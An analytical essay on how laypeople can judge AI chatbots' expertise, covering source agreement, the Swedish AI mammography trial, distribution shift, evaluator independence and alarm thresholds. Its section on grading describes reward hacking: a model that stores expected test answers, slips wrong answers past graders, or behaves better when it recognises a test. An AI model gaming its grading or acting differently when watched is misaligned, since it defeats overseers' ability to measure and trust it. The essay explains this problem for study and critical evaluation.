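A novice can check some statements in an expert's argument, called exoteric, but not others, called esoteric. A chatbot's account of a blood test usually contains both. The anion gap, for example, is the sodium level minus the chloride and carbon dioxide levels. A patient whose report lists 140, 104 and 30 can confirm that her gap is 6 and see that a high carbon dioxide level makes it smaller, but she can't confirm that a gap of 6 is harmless. If the chatbot gets the subtraction wrong, she has good reason to doubt the rest, but correct subtraction does little to support the medical claim.

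Goldman thinks a novice can also learn something from how experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more. He is much warier of speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. The legal scholar Scott Brewer adds that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. Chatbots are an extreme case, since they write fluently about almost anything and their developers compete for users who like how the answers read. A chatbot's ability to answer objections is also weaker evidence of knowledge, because it can produce a plausible objection or reply to nearly any claim.

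Someone who infers expertise from an argument also assumes that the argument reflects how the expert reaches conclusions. A language model's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its own. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that works only in some settings, such as notes in the margins of medical images. Suppose a chatbot explained such a model's diagnosis by describing the shape of the tissue. The explanation could be medically sound and still be unrelated to how the model reached the diagnosis, so a patient would be wrong to take it as a sign of skill.

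### Agreement among sources

A patient who doubts one chatbot can easily ask several others, but a second opinion adds support only if its source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman warns about counting opinions with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no support to what he says.

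Suppose a chatbot calls a test result harmless in 90% of the cases where it is harmless and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. A patient who starts out 50% confident that her result is harmless should be 75% confident after one reassuring answer. She then asks a second chatbot with the same error rates, which agrees with the first in 90% of the cases where the first is correctly reassuring. The second chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence the more often both make the same mistakes, as with a doctor and an AI system.

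| How often the second chatbot repeats a false reassurance | Chance that the result is harmless if both say so |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 90% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 75% |

In the last row, the second answer adds no support for the first. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they could all repeat a mistake that is common in that text. A user has no easy way to find out how much the models' errors overlap. She learns more when two chatbots contradict each other, because at least one must be wrong.

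Agreement is worth more when the sources reach their answers by different routes. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) describes two computer simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other represented whole populations connected by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, and a quirk of either design is unlikely to explain that. But both simulations used the same starting conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions. Similarly, repeating a blood test gives a patient a separate check on the result, whereas asking a second chatbot to read the same numbers does not.

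### Track records

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. The novice can use it because anyone can later check some statements that only experts could assess at first. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't tell which repair it needs but can tell whether the repair worked. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, when there were many possible answers, is probably not guessing.

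One patient's experience shows little, so somebody has to follow many cases until it is clear whether the answers were right. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening in a Swedish trial. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years.

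Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Few AI systems have a record this good. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in other ways. Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial.

The improvement is harder to interpret than it appears from the percentages. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). The groups were nearly equal in size and should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones probably would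 not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many such harmless cancers it found.

ecancer also reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. That is the best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and left open whether it was better.

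The record is also for radiologists and software working together. Sánchez describes another trial, in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. A patient whose doctor uses an accurate system therefore can't assume that the doctor's decisions are equally accurate.

### When a model games its grading

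If a tumour appears a year after a clear mammogram, the reading counts as a failure, however convincing it was. Tests of chatbots often have no later outcome to check the answers against. Instead, a person or a program grades them. Developers use similar graders in training, which makes a chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. If a grader can't distinguish correct answers from ones that only look correct, training encourages both. Manzini and colleagues list this problem, called specification gaming or reward hacking, among those that AI safety researchers study.

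For example, a model might have to write a program that passes ten tests. It could write a program that solves the problem, or one that stores the ten expected answers and returns them. Both programs would score 100%, but the one with stored answers would fail on almost any new input.

Gaming a test can raise a model's score even as the model gets worse. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 test problems and gets wrong answers past the grader on another 20, for a score of 90%. If the next version solves 68 and gets wrong answers past the grader on 28, its score rises to 96%. A model that could recognise a test might also behave better during it than in ordinary use, in which case even perfect grading would measure only its behaviour in tests.

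A careful user can often spot ordinary mistakes. But when a system is trained against a grader, the mistakes that remain are the ones the grader missed, so a user who judges answers by the same signs will probably miss them too. She should give more weight to results that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, such as whether a program works on new data.

### Does a good record carry over to new conditions?

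Even an honest test measures a model's accuracy only on cases like those tested. Grote and colleagues explain that developers can reliably estimate a model's accuracy by testing it on randomly chosen cases that they kept out of training. If the model gets 950 of 1,000 right, its accuracy on similar cases is probably between about 93.6% and 96.4%. But if one patient in five at a new hospital belongs to a group on which the model is only 60% accurate, and it remains 95% accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy there will be 88%.

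Conditions can change without the system's users noticing. The virus that causes COVID-19 mutated until many of its early symptoms no longer predicted infection well. Sánchez reports that a sepsis model already in use at hospitals scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A mammography system's results can also depend on the machine that took the image. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each of three devices had its own alarm threshold.

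The Swedish trial used one type of mammography device, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The software has also changed since then. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the trial used version 1.7. In a later comparison, that version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5% of them. The newer version may well be better, but a hospital that installs it will be using software that the trial did not test.

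Durán and Formanek's theory, computational reliabilism, says what could justify someone in relying on a system despite such changes. Like testimonial reliabilism, it holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even a computation with too many steps for anyone to follow. Standard reliabilism doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking so. They describe four sources of such reasons:

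- verification, which checks that the program correctly carries out the intended model, and validation, which compares its results with the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and judge whether results are plausible.

They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself, though fields such as climate science have to rely on it more because data for validation are scarce. They also warn that a method that has long succeeded in one field may be unreliable in another.

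In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a system is reliable only if it would usually be right across a suitable range of cases, including ones that haven't yet come up, so a good track record isn't enough. He gives the cautionary example of a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, which it did with about 95% accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a face doesn't show.

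Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is meant to provide. A history of use and expert approval are good evidence only in a field with settled standards for using such systems, and fields often adopt AI before those standards exist. Courts, for instance, have not agreed on how much weight a judge should give an algorithm's risk score. A layperson also can't verify or validate anything herself, so she can only ask whether competent people have done so.

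### Appraisal by other experts

Goldman counts formal qualifications as appraisals, because experts award them to people whose competence they have tested. Once a novice has confirmed some experts' skill from their track records, she can reasonably trust the people they train or recommend. Exam results are weaker evidence of an AI system's competence. A doctor who has passed a licensing exam has usually also spent years treating patients under supervision, whereas a model that passes the same exam may have shown only that it can answer exam questions.

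In mathematics, a computer program can do much of the checking. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program confirms that every step follows from the ones before. Many recent mathematical results from AI systems come with proofs of this kind. It doesn't matter whether the author is honest, skilled or human, because the checker would reject a faulty step from anyone.

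Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives zero if the numbers' type has no negatives. Someone who used that type for a company's revenue and costs could get a valid proof that revenue minus costs is never below zero, even though companies can lose money. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes this point about cryptography, where experts often have to check how the author has formulated the theorem. But checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and many people can do it independently.

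Some results in cryptography are even easier to confirm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. Anyone with the code can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it forges a signature on a message they choose. Like Goldman's eclipse, this test lets many more people answer a question that only experts could answer before.

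The evidence for a later discovery was very different. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers. They withheld their methods, which could help attackers. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told reporters two days earlier that there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The agency agreed with the US government that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

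This is good evidence that the discovery is real. Whitehouse's agency has the expertise to judge it, and a false confirmation would damage the agency's reputation. The companies also said they would move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and they would be unlikely to make that effort for a false result. But Whitehouse gave no specifics, so outsiders can't tell whether his staff reproduced the result or relied on someone else's account of it.

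A layperson depends on experts whether a proof is published or the methods are withheld, since few people can read a Lean statement. But more people could expose a mistake in a published proof. Anyone with the right training can examine the proof and its theorem, so even a student could find a flaw and embarrass a large company. Only the companies and the officials they have briefed can examine withheld methods, so a mistake they all made could last much longer.

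Official appraisals can also seem to conflict. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* describes a joint statement in which three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In separate advice, the NSA said that these advances, together with quantum computing, presented a "significant threat". Steve Povolny, a security researcher, thinks the two statements address different questions. Well-implemented encryption may be safe today, but an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once better methods exist. The joint statement is therefore relevant to someone who wants to know whether her bank account is safe this week, but someone whose medical records must stay private for thirty years needs the NSA's separate advice.

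Most appraisals of AI systems come from the developer or from evaluators who depend on the developer for access. The value of the third-party oversight that Manzini and colleagues recommend therefore depends on how much access evaluators get and whether the developer can block or delay their reports or remove parts of them. An evaluator who can use only the finished product may miss a problem that training records or earlier versions would reveal.

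A developer's right to block reports can make a favourable one nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, and a reader initially thinks a system has a 50% chance of being safe. If the evaluator always publishes, an approval should raise her estimate to 75%. Now suppose the developer hires five independent evaluators and releases only a favourable report. Even an unsafe system has about an 83% chance of getting at least one approval, so the report should raise her estimate only to about 55%. A reader should therefore find out whether the evaluator was free to publish an unfavourable report before she relies on its approval.

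### Interests and biases

A novice can often learn about experts' interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives a novice reason to look for research that drug companies didn't fund. It doesn't prove that the companies distorted results, since they may mostly have sponsored studies of drugs they already expected to do well.

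A company's warning about its own AI model isn't always an admission against its interests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies, as they prepared to sell shares to the public, were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. The cryptography announcement could serve both aims, because finding the weaknesses showed what the models could do, and the assurance about immediate danger could calm regulators. Both claims may still be true, but because they could also benefit the company, the British agency's agreement with both is more valuable.

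A bias that a whole field shares is harder for a novice to detect. Researchers who compete for funding may all overstate the strength of their evidence, so asking another expert in the same field won't reveal the bias. Many people qualified to appraise AI systems have worked for AI companies or hope to. Critics can have interests too, for instance if they sell a rival product or are known for their warnings.

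### Who decides which errors to risk?

Interests also affect results even when nobody misreports anything, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because the evidence they should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

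Most diagnostic AI systems give each image a score, and people choose the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. The table shows possible results for three thresholds among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

| Threshold for an alarm | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 51 | 9 | 400 |
| High | 42 | 18 | 150 |

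Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds six more cancers and causes 600 more false alarms, or 100 for each additional cancer found. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a needless recall, which facts about the software can't settle. The two kinds of error also affect different women. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* explains that the right balance also depends on the system's job. A system that decides which patients are urgent should miss almost no urgent cases, even if it raises many false alarms.

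A threshold can be wrong even when the system is accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a study at two screening services. Researchers set the first thresholds from historical data. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers changed the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system was as good at ranking cancers above healthy cases as it had been in earlier tests, so a report of its accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

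Whoever sets the threshold may not be harmed by the errors. A company that fears lawsuits over missed cancers has a reason to set it low, while a health service that pays for follow-up tests has a reason to set it high. An insurer could profit from putting doubtful cases in its higher price band. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that such choices arise throughout research, for example when a scientist decides whether a borderline slide of rat tissue shows a tumour. For an AI system, these choices include how people labelled unclear images in its training data, which a patient has almost no chance of finding out.

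Stephen John has argued that scientists who address the public should use fixed, high standards of evidence, because the people in their audience have very different things at stake. A health chatbot's audience is at least as varied, but the chatbot can ask each user about her situation and adjust its advice. Its developer still influences how readily it tells people to see a doctor. A patient who gets a reassuring answer should therefore want to know how often the chatbot reassures people who turn out to be ill, as well as how often it is right overall.
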